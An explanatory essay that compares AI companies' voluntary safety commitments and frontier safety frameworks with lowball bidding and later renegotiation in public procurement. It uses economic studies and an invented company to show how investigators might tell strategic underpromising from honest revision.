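# Voluntary AI safety commitments as lowball bids that are renegotiated later

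## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish the test results, set aside resources for safety research and, in some cases, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law required them. Governments have begun to write a few of these practices into law, but most were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

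Companies have since loosened some of these promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found commitments that seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification.

A contractor bidding to replace a public bridge may offer a price it doesn't expect to hold, then ask for more once the old bridge is down and the client can't switch to another contractor. The first offer is a lowball bid, and the later change of terms is renegotiation. An AI company would be doing the equivalent if it promised more safety than it expected to deliver, then loosened the promise after others had come to depend on it. The record of AI safety promises may fit this pattern, or honest error, learning and changed conditions may explain it better.

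### Why companies promise what no law requires

The alternative to a voluntary commitment is often a law. The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 intended them to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. A government that already has such promises may feel less pressure to write rules. No signatory gave this as a reason for making promises, so the motive is an inference, but later events are consistent with it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

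Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Customers are another audience, since the July 2023 text lists successful products and public confidence among the reasons for testing models.

A company can make a commitment and later renegotiate it without having acted in bad faith. Managers may make a promise because they think it is right, and safety staff can cite a public promise when a launch date is close. When a promise is announced, outsiders cannot tell whether it is sincere or calculated.

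Some promises also required little change when companies made them. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item on the July 2023 pledges, remarked that the companies may already have been following most of them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported much the same about some measures in the 2026 accord. The lowball theory is a poor fit for a promise to continue an existing practice, since the company can plainly keep it. The theory better fits promises that become harder to keep later, such as a promise to hold back a finished model while a rival sells one.

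### Three kinds of promise

Pledges to governments are the most ceremonial. Officials and companies agree on a list of commitments, and executives endorse it at a summit or at the White House. The Biden administration drafted the July 2023 commitments in consultation with the companies. One text has to suit every signatory, so the wording tends to be broad.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe dangers and on what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found twelve companies with such a document. Each company writes its framework alone and addresses it to nobody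 in particular. The frameworks overlap with government pledges, because at a 2024 summit in Seoul sixteen organisations promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish one.

The remaining kind is a single public promise of a stated amount of money, staff or computing power for safety work. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power to one research programme. Only the company can see how it divides up its computers, so this promise is hard for outsiders to check, even though having a number should make this kind the easiest to check.

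Each kind of promise has relying parties, the people and institutions that act on it. For example, a legislator drops a bill, a researcher chooses a job at one company over another, or an investor or customer signs a contract. By the time a company changes the terms, these parties have already acted and may not be able to reverse their decisions.

### How a framework works

Frameworks require certain protections to be in place if a model is found to have a certain dangerous capability. Northlake, an invented company, can serve as the example.

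Northlake's framework starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches the biology threshold if it can give a science graduate substantial help towards making a known biological weapon.

Nobody can measure that ability by inspecting the model, so Northlake gives forty science graduates a written planning exercise. Half may use the model and half only a search engine, and specialists mark the answers. Northlake has decided beforehand that the model crosses the threshold if the group using it scores at least twice as high as the other group. The group using the new model averages 61 points and the other group 24, so the model crosses the threshold.

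At this point, Northlake's framework requires two safeguards. The first is a set of filters that block at least 99% of dangerous requests in trials by outside testers. The second is security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any filters.

Northlake's security passes, but its filters block only 93% of the dangerous requests, so the framework requires it to hold the release until they block 99%. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Northlake's commitment covers only release, while a stricter one would also cover training.

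Northlake chose the exercise, the factor of two and the 99%, and it decides whether it has met them. Real frameworks leave even more to the company's judgement. In METR's survey, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to predict what the company will do, and equally hard to establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

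### Who can change a promise, and who can enforce it

Each company can change its own framework. All twelve documents in METR's survey provide for updates, and where they name who approves a change, the approvers are part of the company. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to its framework. At G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, an internal board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Some companies take outside advice. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, needs its board's approval to raise its threshold, with input from external advisers. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed, the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on that board. None of the rules that METR quotes allow an outsider to veto a change.

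Companies keep most of the control over their pledges to governments, though these look sturdier because two sides agreed on them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul terms, under which a company's approach "may evolve" if the company gives its reasons in public. The July 2023 text has no amendment procedure. Promises of resources seldom have one either, so whoever controls the budget can change the promise and may not have to tell anyone.

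Enforcement is weaker still. A city can sue a contractor who walks off the site, but a government that has accepted a voluntary pledge has bought nothing and has no contract to sue on. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. The accord provides for outside auditors hired by the companies, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

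In the United States, consumer protection law is probably the best legal basis for enforcing these commitments. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the July 2023 pledges, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that break public promises to consumers, including promises to follow voluntary principles. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with US-EU privacy schemes, and the states have nearly identical powers.

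The argument works well against a company that breaks its promise, but less well against one that publicly rewrites the promise and then keeps the new version, which the frameworks' update clauses allow. California has since gone further, with fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

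So enforcement falls mostly to the people who relied on the promises. Employees can resign or speak out, customers can leave, and legislators can pass the law they had put off.

### The main promises, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: OpenAI promises a fifth of the computing power it has secured so far to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments at the White House.
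- September 2023: More companies accept a nearly identical list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen organisations sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
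- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 bring out frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, a flurry described by Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) sign the White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board review.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, which Stan lists as 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

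### Weakened, delayed, reinterpreted

A promise can lose force in several ways, and the words for them describe what happened to the terms, whatever the company's motive.

A company weakens a commitment when it changes the terms to demand less. For example, Northlake would weaken its pause commitment by replacing "we will hold the release" with "we may hold the release". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, treats a change as material only if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

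A company delays a commitment when it misses the deadline without changing the terms. The Seoul signatories promised frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but METR's December 2025 list includes none from six of the original sixteen: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. (METR may have left out documents that it did not regard as frontier frameworks, so the actual number may be lower.) Without a new date, such a delay is hard to tell from a dropped promise.

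A company reinterprets a commitment when it keeps the words but reads them as requiring less. For example, the July 2023 promise to test new models covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a signatory could decide that its new flagship only matches the frontier and skip the tests. Reinterpretation is the hardest of these changes to catch because there is no revised text to compare with the original.

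## How lowball bidding works in public contracts

A town seldom has two water companies, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would waste money. Its one company can then charge more or less what it likes. Edwin Chadwick, a Victorian reformer, thought an auction could solve this. The town would give the monopoly for some years to whichever company promised the best terms. The World Bank credits Chadwick with distinguishing this competition "for the field" from competition "within the field". The American economist Harold Demsetz revived the idea in 1968 as an alternative to regulation.

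Oliver Williamson, another economist, thought the auction left much of the problem unsolved. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Williamson (1976) tried to separate the activities that need some form of regulation from those that markets handle well, with particular attention to cable television. Companies may compete fiercely for a franchise, but the bidding ends quickly and the contract runs for years. During those years the winning company and the town must settle whatever the contract left open, after the losing bidders have gone. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of the main ideas of transaction-cost economics, the study of what it costs people to make and enforce agreements, back to this dispute.

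### From many bidders to one

In the earlier bridge example, the city invites bids and gives the job to the cheapest qualified firm. It can compare prices easily but has much more trouble judging whether a firm can do the work at its price, so a low bid has an advantage even if it is unrealistic.

The winner then signs an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every situation that may arise. The gaps may be nobody's fault, since no one knows exactly what lies under a riverbed before digging. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) reports that Boston's "Big Dig" highway project had 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts, with $1.6 billion in cost overruns. About $1.1 billion of that resulted from deficient designs.

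Once work begins, the city depends on the winning contractor. Suppose the bridge is half built and the contractor needs another 60 to finish it. A replacement would charge 100, because it would have to inspect the existing work, bring in its own equipment and take on the risk of faults it didn't cause. The city is better off paying the first contractor any amount below 100 than replacing it.

The contractor can therefore ask for up to 40 more than the remaining work costs, and no rival is there to offer less. Economists call this hold-up. Before the award, the contractor would have lost the job by asking for that much.

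Instead of more money, a contractor may get a later deadline or a lower standard, or may do less than it promised. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* describes a version of this in Williamson's later work, where a franchise holder skimps on maintenance if the town cannot observe the condition of the pipes or cables. No renegotiation is needed then, because the town does not know that it is getting less.

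### A simple model of the bidding

Suppose the work will cost a firm c, and the firm expects to win a concession worth r later. If the initial price is p, the firm expects a profit of p + r − c. It would break even at a price of c − r, so it bids as if that were its cost.

The arithmetic is simplest in an auction that gives the job to the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. A firm's own bid then determines whether it wins, but not how much it gets. Bidding above c − r risks losing a profitable job, and bidding below it risks winning an unprofitable one, so the best bid is exactly c − r. (In most real tenders the winner gets its own bid. Firms then add a margin, but an expected concession still pulls their bids down.)

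Firm A can do the job for 100 and firm B for 110. With no renegotiation, they bid 100 and 110, A wins, and the buyer pays 110.

If both firms expect a concession of 30, they bid 70 and 80, and A wins at a first price of 80. A later collects its 30, so the buyer again pays 110 in total. Competition has lowered the first price by the full amount of the concession. The buyer will see a cost overrun of 30 and may feel cheated, but it pays no more than it would have without the concession.

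The result changes if B expects to gain more from the renegotiation than A does. Suppose A expects to gain 5 and B expects to gain 30. A bids 95 and B bids 80, so B wins the contract at A's price of 95. With the 30 from renegotiation, B collects 125 and makes a profit of 15.

| | No renegotiation | Both expect 30 | A expects 5, B expects 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's bid | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| B's bid | 110 | 80 | 80 |
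| Winner | A | A | B |
| First price | 110 | 80 | 95 |
| Buyer's total payment | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| Cost of the work | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Winner's profit | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The buyer pays 15 more than it would have without renegotiation. Of that, 10 is waste, because the firm with higher building costs got the job, and 5 is extra profit. B wins whenever its advantage in renegotiation (here 25) is bigger than its disadvantage in cost (here 10), so the auction rewards skill at bargaining as much as skill at building. The buyer would not notice this on the day of the award, because an initial price of 95 looks better than 110.

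Renegotiation can also do harm when all the firms expect the same concession. Suppose each must spend 4 on lawyers and delays to get the concession of 30. They bid 74 and 84, A wins at 84, and the buyer ends up paying 114. A's profit is still 10, so the buyer has covered the 4 that A spent on haggling.

### Firms that can walk away

So far r has been certain, but usually it is a gamble. B's 30 might be a 60% chance of getting 50 and a 40% chance of getting nothing. On average B still earns 15, but if the buyer refuses, B has to do a job that costs 110 for a price of 95.

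This doesn't hold if B can abandon the contract at no cost after learning the buyer's answer and before spending anything. B then does the work only if it gets the extra 50, so it breaks even at a first price of 60 and can bid that instead of 80. A firm with a reputation and assets to lose can't do this, because it would lose more by quitting than by finishing the job at a loss.

The ability to default therefore limits a firm's losses if the gamble fails. It also makes the gamble more likely to succeed, because the firm's threat to stop work is believable. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, reviews a family of models that work this way. Even if only some bidders can credibly threaten to default, the others have to lower their prices to compete.

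Chang, Salmon and Saral studied the same problem with a model and a laboratory experiment in *Procurement Auctions with Renegotiation and Wealth Constraints* (2013). Buyers usually defend renegotiation as a way to help sellers that honestly underestimated their costs. In the experiment, it rarely solved that problem. According to the paper's abstract, its main effect was to give an advantage to sellers with "a credible commitment of default" if they had bid too low.

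In a follow-up experiment, reported in *The adverse effects of renegotiation in procurement auctions with endogenous liability*, Chang (2019) let sellers put a spin-off company between themselves and the contract, so that less of their own money was at risk. The sellers then bid and renegotiated more aggressively. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of limited liability, which is seldom possible with field data, but it leaves out the trade reputation that real contractors usually have to protect.

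### Public works in Turin

In Italy in the 1990s, unreliable contractors underbid so systematically that the government began to demand larger deposits from firms that won with unusually low prices. It then changed the auctions, in which firms bid by offering a discount on the maximum price the authority will pay. Under the new rule, an algorithm excluded the steepest discounts, and the firm with the largest remaining discount won. This removed the reward for underbidding but made the auctions easy to rig. Investigators in the Turin area accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels.

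In January 2003, after a collusion case became public, the city of Turin went back to awarding contracts to the bidder offering the steepest discount, unless its engineers judged the bid unrealistic. The county of Turin did the same two months later. The national government challenged both changes in court, which discouraged other authorities from following until the law changed in 2006. Decarolis could therefore compare changes in Turin's contracts after 2003 with changes at similar authorities that kept the old rule. Most of the contracts were for simple roadworks.

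In the city, the winning discount grew by about 13% of the maximum price. Cost overruns also grew by about 6% of the maximum price, so renegotiation cancelled nearly half of the apparent saving. Estimates of this loss vary with the comparison group, from between a third and a half of the saving in the 2013 text to half or more in the abstract of the published version, Decarolis (2014). Delays grew by about 28% of the time allowed in the contract.

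The effects were smaller in the county, where winning discounts grew by about 8% of the maximum price. Overruns and delays increased about a third as much as in the city, too little to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that the county checked more carefully whether low bids were realistic, which would explain why it became much slower to award contracts. It also had less money of its own to cover overruns, so contractors may have expected less extra payment.

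Even after the overruns, the change lowered the final cost of a project in Turin by roughly 8% of the maximum price. A buyer that looked only at the overruns would have wrongly concluded that competition on price didn't save money.

The evidence on overruns is also weaker than the evidence on prices. When Decarolis allowed for separate trends in each authority, he still found an effect on discounts, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. He also could not tell from the data why performance got worse. Firms that could easily default may have won more often, or winners may have taken fewer precautions against problems. Winners may also have more often been the bidders that underestimated the cost most, a problem known as the winner's curse. Such a bidder has made an honest mistake, but from outside its contract looks like a deliberate lowball bid, with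 a low price followed by a request for more money.

An older study by Cameron, which Decarolis summarises, found a similar trade-off in 93 long-term contracts under which utilities in five American states bought electricity during the 1980s. Awarding a contract by auction instead of negotiation raised the probability of a breach by 50%.

### Roads in Vermont and California

American road contractors can profit from a change to a job without lowering their total bid. The state lists each item the job needs, with an estimated quantity, and firms bid a price per unit. The lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the state pays for the quantities the job actually uses.

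In an example from Bajari and colleagues, a contractor bids $25 a ton for 25,000 tons of asphalt, $9 a square yard for 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, and $250 for some rumble strips, a total of $715,250. Based on the plans, it expects the job to need 30,000 tons of asphalt and only 7,000 square yards of sidewalk. It raises its asphalt price to $26.60 and cuts its sidewalk price to $5, which is called skewing the bid. The total is still $715,250, so the contractor is just as likely to win, but it now expects to collect $20,000 more.

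Contractors in Vermont had good reason to expect contracts to change after bidding. The state auctioned 312 construction projects between May 2004 and December 2009, and 256 of them had change orders, which are formal amendments to the work or the price. In those 256, winning bids averaged 2.3% below the state engineers' estimate, and final payments averaged 5.6% above it. Some changes were fairly predictable. The quantity of one type of asphalt paving went up in 25 of the 85 contracts that included it, while the quantity of one type of steel guardrail went up in none of its 91 contracts.

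Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, tested whether firms used such patterns. Firms don't publish what each item costs them, so the economists estimated these costs from the bids. They assumed that each firm chose the bid that maximised its expected profit, given how its rivals tended to bid, and calculated the costs that would have made that bid the best choice. They then compared profit margins in similar road projects with and without increases in quantity.

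The median margin on items whose quantities later rose was 12–16%, compared with 5–7% on the same items in projects where quantities did not rise. Firms seem to have offset these higher margins by charging less for other items. In projects with a renegotiated item, the median margin on the other items was about 2%, compared with nearly 5% on such items in projects without renegotiation. Overall margins were 3–4 percentage points higher in renegotiated projects.

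The item comparison covers only six kinds of work, and all the margins depend on the assumption that firms bid optimally. Vermont's market is also concentrated, with two firms winning a third of the projects. But the pattern of high margins on some items and low margins on others is hard to explain unless firms were forecasting the changes. The published version, Jung and colleagues (2019), reports the same pattern.

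Skewing is milder than the lowball bid in the worked example, because the contractor does the work at the unit prices it promised and nobody has to give in to a threat. But in both cases, the bidder profits from knowing more than the buyer about how the contract will change.

California's contractors also anticipated changes, but they responded by bidding higher. Bajari and colleagues examined 414 paving contracts that the state's transport department awarded in 1999 and 2000. For some kinds of change, each dollar a firm expected in later payments was associated with a bid about two dollars higher. If those payments were pure profit, each expected dollar should have lowered the bid by a dollar.

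The likely explanation is that changes cost the contractor more than the state paid for them. A change can halve the amount of asphalt a crew lays in a day, and an argument over who should pay for the delay can end in court. In the final version of the study, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate these adaptation costs at 7.5–14% of the winning bid. Contractors passed them on to the state in their bids, as the two firms in the example above did with the 4 they spent on haggling.

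This is evidence that not every renegotiated contract began as a lowball bid. Underbidding pays only if the concession is worth more than the trouble of getting it, and for many Californian paving jobs it apparently wasn't. The state could also reject bids with odd unit prices, which limited how much bidders could skew them.

Economists disagree about how far the Californian result applies elsewhere. Jung and colleagues could not detect adaptation costs across whole projects in Vermont, although they found higher unit costs on the renegotiated items. Jung (2016), in *Renegotiation on incomplete procurement contracts*, found substantial adaptation costs in Vermont when the state added work outside the original contract. The disagreement may come partly from the kind of change, since laying more of the same asphalt probably disrupts a job less than digging up ground nobody had planned to touch.

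### Power stations in India

The closest real match to the worked example comes from India, where electricity distributors auctioned long contracts for the output of very large power stations. Coal is a major cost for such a station, and its price can change a lot over the life of a contract. The auction rules therefore let a bidder tie part of its price to the price of coal, so that its income would rise with its costs.

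Ryan (2020), in *Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency*, collected data on bids and later changes and found that renegotiation after cost shocks was nevertheless widespread. This seems odd at first, because companies were asking for relief from a risk they could have covered in their bids.

Ryan then compared companies' exposure to coal prices with a measure of how well connected each company was. According to the 2018 version of the paper, connected companies tied less of their price to the price of coal. This was a risk, but it would give them grounds to renegotiate if coal became expensive. An unconnected company that took the same risk might have had to absorb the loss.

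Ryan also estimated the companies' costs and expectations, and concluded that they had offered power below cost because they expected to gain from renegotiation. With strict enforcement, bids would have risen enough to cover costs, but profit margins would have fallen sharply as a share of total contract value. Production would also have become cheaper, because the contracts would have gone to companies with lower costs instead of companies with better prospects in a renegotiation. In the worked example, strict enforcement likewise moves the job from B to A.

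These last results come from simulations, so they depend on the model of bidding used. The choice to leave coal costs uncovered is more direct evidence. Companies made that choice before the award, when they could have chosen otherwise, and bad luck with coal prices cannot easily explain it. Optimism might explain why a company left its price fixed, but not why the connected companies did so more than the rest.

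### Early renegotiation in Latin America

From the late 1980s, Latin American governments handed many of their roads, ports and water systems to private operators under long franchises. These contracts are the best-known case of large-scale renegotiation, and *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), a World Bank book, studies them. Across the region, governments and operators have renegotiated about 68% of public-private infrastructure contracts, on average only a year after signing. The share is 87% for water, 78% for transport and 41% for electricity. Renegotiation came after about ten months on average for water and 1.7 years for electricity.

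The timing of renegotiations is more suspicious than their frequency. Some revision is almost inevitable over a contract that lasts for decades. But relatively little can happen in the first year that the parties could not have foreseen, so an operator that asks for new terms that soon may have planned to do so when it bid.

Yet early renegotiation has other possible causes. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) presents a model in which renegotiation happens because governments enforce contracts imperfectly, and tests it on nearly 1,000 franchises. The model also allows for economic shocks, the design of the contract and the strength of the regulator. For instance, a currency crisis soon after signing could ruin an operator that had bid in good faith.

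Governments also reopen contracts. A companion paper, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, studied renegotiations that governments started, using 307 water and transport projects in five countries between 1989 and 2000. Some of these changes could make both sides better off, while others shifted profit from the operator to the government. Counting these together with renegotiations started by operators overstates how often operators sought better terms. Having a regulator in place when the contract was awarded mattered for both kinds, which fits the idea that both bidders and governments take advantage of weak enforcement.

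### Overruns that save the buyer money

Herweg and Schwarz (2017), in *Optimal Cost Overruns*, argue that a buyer may do well to choose a procedure that leads to an overrun, whereas the cases so far treat overruns as a sign of trouble or at best as neutral. In their model, the buyer can order a standard design or a fancy one, awards the contract on price alone, and cannot commit to not renegotiating. If firms' costs differ more for the fancy design than for the standard one, the buyer should auction the standard design and upgrade later.

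The reason, according to the 2016 version of *Optimal Cost Overruns*, is that a simple design makes the auction more competitive. In an invented example, Firm C can build the standard design for 100 and the fancy one for 130, while Firm D would need 104 and 150. The buyer wants the fancy design, which is worth 60 more to it than the standard one.

If the buyer auctions the fancy design, again paying the second-lowest bid, C wins at 150 and makes a profit of 20. C has such a large advantage in fancy work that competition from D does little to lower the price.

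If the buyer auctions the standard design, the firms are almost equal. Both know that the buyer will want to upgrade and will split the gain with the winner. The upgrade is worth 60 to the buyer and would cost C 30, so C expects half of the gain, or 15. The same upgrade would cost D 46, so D expects only 7. C bids 85, D bids 97, and C wins at a price of 97. The buyer then pays C another 45 for the upgrade, 30 for its cost and 15 for C's share of the gain.

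The final price is 142. That is 8 less than the buyer would have paid by asking for the fancy design at the start, which would have cost 150, and the cheaper firm still did the work. A newspaper would probably call the project a failure, because the price rose by nearly half from the original 97.

The efficiency argument holds only if the firm that is cheaper at the standard design is also the right one for the fancy design, and if the winner cannot take too much of the gain from the upgrade. If C could take all of it, the buyer would pay 150 either way. In the example, the buyer also gets a better bridge or road for its extra money. The argument does not cover overruns in which the buyer pays more for the same work, or the same for less work.

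The size of an overrun is therefore weak evidence of whether a bid was honest. Firm B in the first example later asked for another 30 and firm C for another 45, but C's buyer saved money and B's buyer lost it. To tell an honest bid from a dishonest one, an investigator would need to know what the extra money bought and what the firm expected when it bid.

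## How to tell a lowball promise from an honest one

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which US agencies follow when they buy things, calls lowball bidding "buying-in". FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) defines it as submitting an offer below anticipated costs while expecting to raise the price after the award or win overpriced follow-on contracts. The definition depends on what the bidder expects when it bids, so a firm that bids too low by mistake has not bought in, even if it later asks for more money.

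In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, law professors Ayres and Klass argue that people who make a promise normally also tell the listener that they intend to keep it. That statement is true or false when they make it, whatever happens later. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, Ayres and Klass want courts to read it as a claim that the promiser is at least 50% likely to keep the promise. By that standard, an AI company makes a lowball promise if it privately thinks it will probably deliver less safety than it promises.

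### Bids and payments without a contract

An AI company's bid is the safety it promises, so promising more safety corresponds to a contractor quoting a lower price for a bridge. In return, the company gets regulatory restraint, recruits, customers and trust from the parties that rely on its promise. It renegotiates by revising its policy after it has received these.

Suppose Northlake, the invented company, would gain 20 in such benefits by promising to hold back unsafe models. It sees a 60% chance that a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready. It would then lose 50 by holding back the model, or 10 in reputation by dropping the promise. If Northlake means to keep the promise, it expects to lose 30 (60% of 50), so the promise isn't worth making. If it means to drop the promise, it expects to lose only 6 (60% of 10), so the promise is well worth making. Being able to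 back out with little loss encourages generous promises, as it did for the contractors that could walk away.

Suppose a rival, Southmere, honestly puts the chance at 30%. It expects to lose 15 and gain 20, so it makes the same promise and means it. But if a model crosses the threshold, Southmere also has to choose between losing 50 and losing 10, and it may give in. Outsiders would then see both rivals make the same promise and later revise it in the same way.

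The comparison with procurement has limits, partly because a company that signs a voluntary commitment doesn't shut out its rivals. Fifteen companies made the 2023 White House commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A contractor that bids too high loses the job, but an AI company that promises less than its rivals can still build and sell models. It might lose some recruits or customers, so it still has some reason to overpromise, but probably less than a bidder in an auction.

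A voluntary safety commitment also has no single buyer or agreed price. A legislator and a job applicant want different things from it, and neither can bargain over its terms on behalf of everyone else. Decarolis could measure overruns in Turin as a percentage of a contract price, but nobody has agreed how much regulatory restraint a promise of safety testing is worth, so the overrun can't be calculated if the company tests less. A legislator who drops a bill after a company makes a promise might have dropped it anyway.

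The biggest difference is that a contractor needs the city's consent to change the terms, while an AI company can usually change them alone, without facing a court. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the voluntary commitments of leading companies weakest in institutional design.

The power to revise a commitment makes lowballing easier and deceit harder to prove. Ayres and Klass would let a promiser argue that the context, such as industry custom, showed that the promise was not a firm statement of intent. A company could cite the update clause in its framework. But whatever the context, they would still take every promise to mean at least that the promiser is not already planning to break it.

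### Five histories of the same revision

If Northlake loosened its pause commitment from "will" to "may", at least five different histories could lie behind the edit.

If Northlake's promise was a strategic underbid, its managers never expected to hold back a finished model. They made the promise for its benefits and planned to loosen it if keeping it became expensive.

A company that breaks a safety promise may have made it honestly but underestimated how hard it would be to keep. For example, it may have wrongly believed that its filters could block 99% of dangerous requests. Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2018), a consultancy's review for Australian road agencies, describes two ways this can happen without dishonesty. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to overestimate a project's benefits and underestimate its costs. The other is the winner's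 curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a project's value tends to win the auction. AI promises aren't auctioned, but the companies that most underestimate the cost of a safeguard are also the most likely to promise it.

Careful bidders can protect themselves against the winner's curse. *The more the merrier?*, a study of 49 toll-road concessions, found that bidders became more cautious when they expected more rivals, though less so where institutions were weak. This is probably because bidders that can renegotiate have less to fear from their own mistakes. If so, commitments that are easy to renegotiate encourage careless promises as well as dishonest ones.

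A third possibility is that a company changes its promise because it has learned something new. Northlake might find that its 99% test mostly measures how well the filters block harmless chemistry homework, and that watching for suspicious accounts protects people better. Changing the promise would then be sensible.

Even when a change is a real improvement, the company may have held it back on purpose. In the model in *Auctions vs. Negotiations* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2015), a seller that knows of a better design keeps quiet until it has won the contract, because it can profit by proposing the change later. An AI company might similarly promise a strict test that it already knows is poor. It therefore matters whether the company already knew its stated reason for the change when it made the promise.

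Outside conditions may also have changed. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Northlake's restraint protects fewer people and loses it more customers. Governments can also prompt changes to an agreement. *Opening the black box of contract renegotiations* examined 61 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru. The parties changed 50 of them, each for the first time within three years of signing. Governments led more of these changes than firms did, even though the timing resembles the early renegotiation that made operators elsewhere in Latin America seem suspicious.

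Finally, the promise may have been talk that never affected conduct. Northlake's executives chose release dates on commercial grounds both before and after the edit. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation displays one set of procedures and works by another. It differs from underbidding because nobody planned to loosen the promise later, and perhaps nobody had any plan for it at all. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious policies easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

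### Six things to check

Each history should leave somewhat different traces. The table shows what an investigator would expect to find if one explanation were the whole story.

| Test | Strategic underbidding | Honest underestimate | Efficient adaptation | Changed outside conditions | Talk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were there exit terms at the start? | Often, and loosely worded | Few, or narrow ones | A review process based on evidence | None, or one that names the event | Vague wording throughout |
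| What did insiders expect? | To loosen the promise | To keep it | To keep the aim but revise the method | To keep it if conditions held | Little thought about keeping it |
| How close was the change to the moment the promise would bind? | Just before | Often just before, as costs became clear | Soon after new evidence | Soon after the outside event | No clear link |
| Did the company collect benefits first? | Yes, by design | Usually, but not by design | Perhaps | Perhaps | Usually |
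| Do changes run in one direction? | Towards looser terms where keeping them is costly | Towards looser terms where costs were underestimated | Both ways | Whichever way conditions push | No clear direction |
| Did the company substitute equal protection? | No | Only what it can afford | Yes | Perhaps in part | New wording, same conduct |

Exit terms are weak evidence on their own. An example is a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. A prudent company includes such terms because it knows it can't foresee everything, and a company that can rewrite its framework at will doesn't need them. Their wording is more informative. An exit that depends on an event outsiders can verify is easier to defend than one that applies whenever the company finds it "appropriate".

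Guasch does not count a change as renegotiation if the original contract provided for it, such as a price adjustment for inflation. On that view, a company that uses a competitor clause is only following its own terms. But people who relied on the original safeguards still lose them, so it matters how clearly the company explained the clause when it made the promise.

Records from the time of the promise that show what insiders expected are the most direct evidence of whether it was honest. An executive who later says "we always knew this might change" may be remembering selectively, and so may a former employee who says the promise was never serious. Insiders may also have disagreed with each other. For example, safety staff could have expected the company to keep a pause commitment that the finance department had left out of its forecasts.

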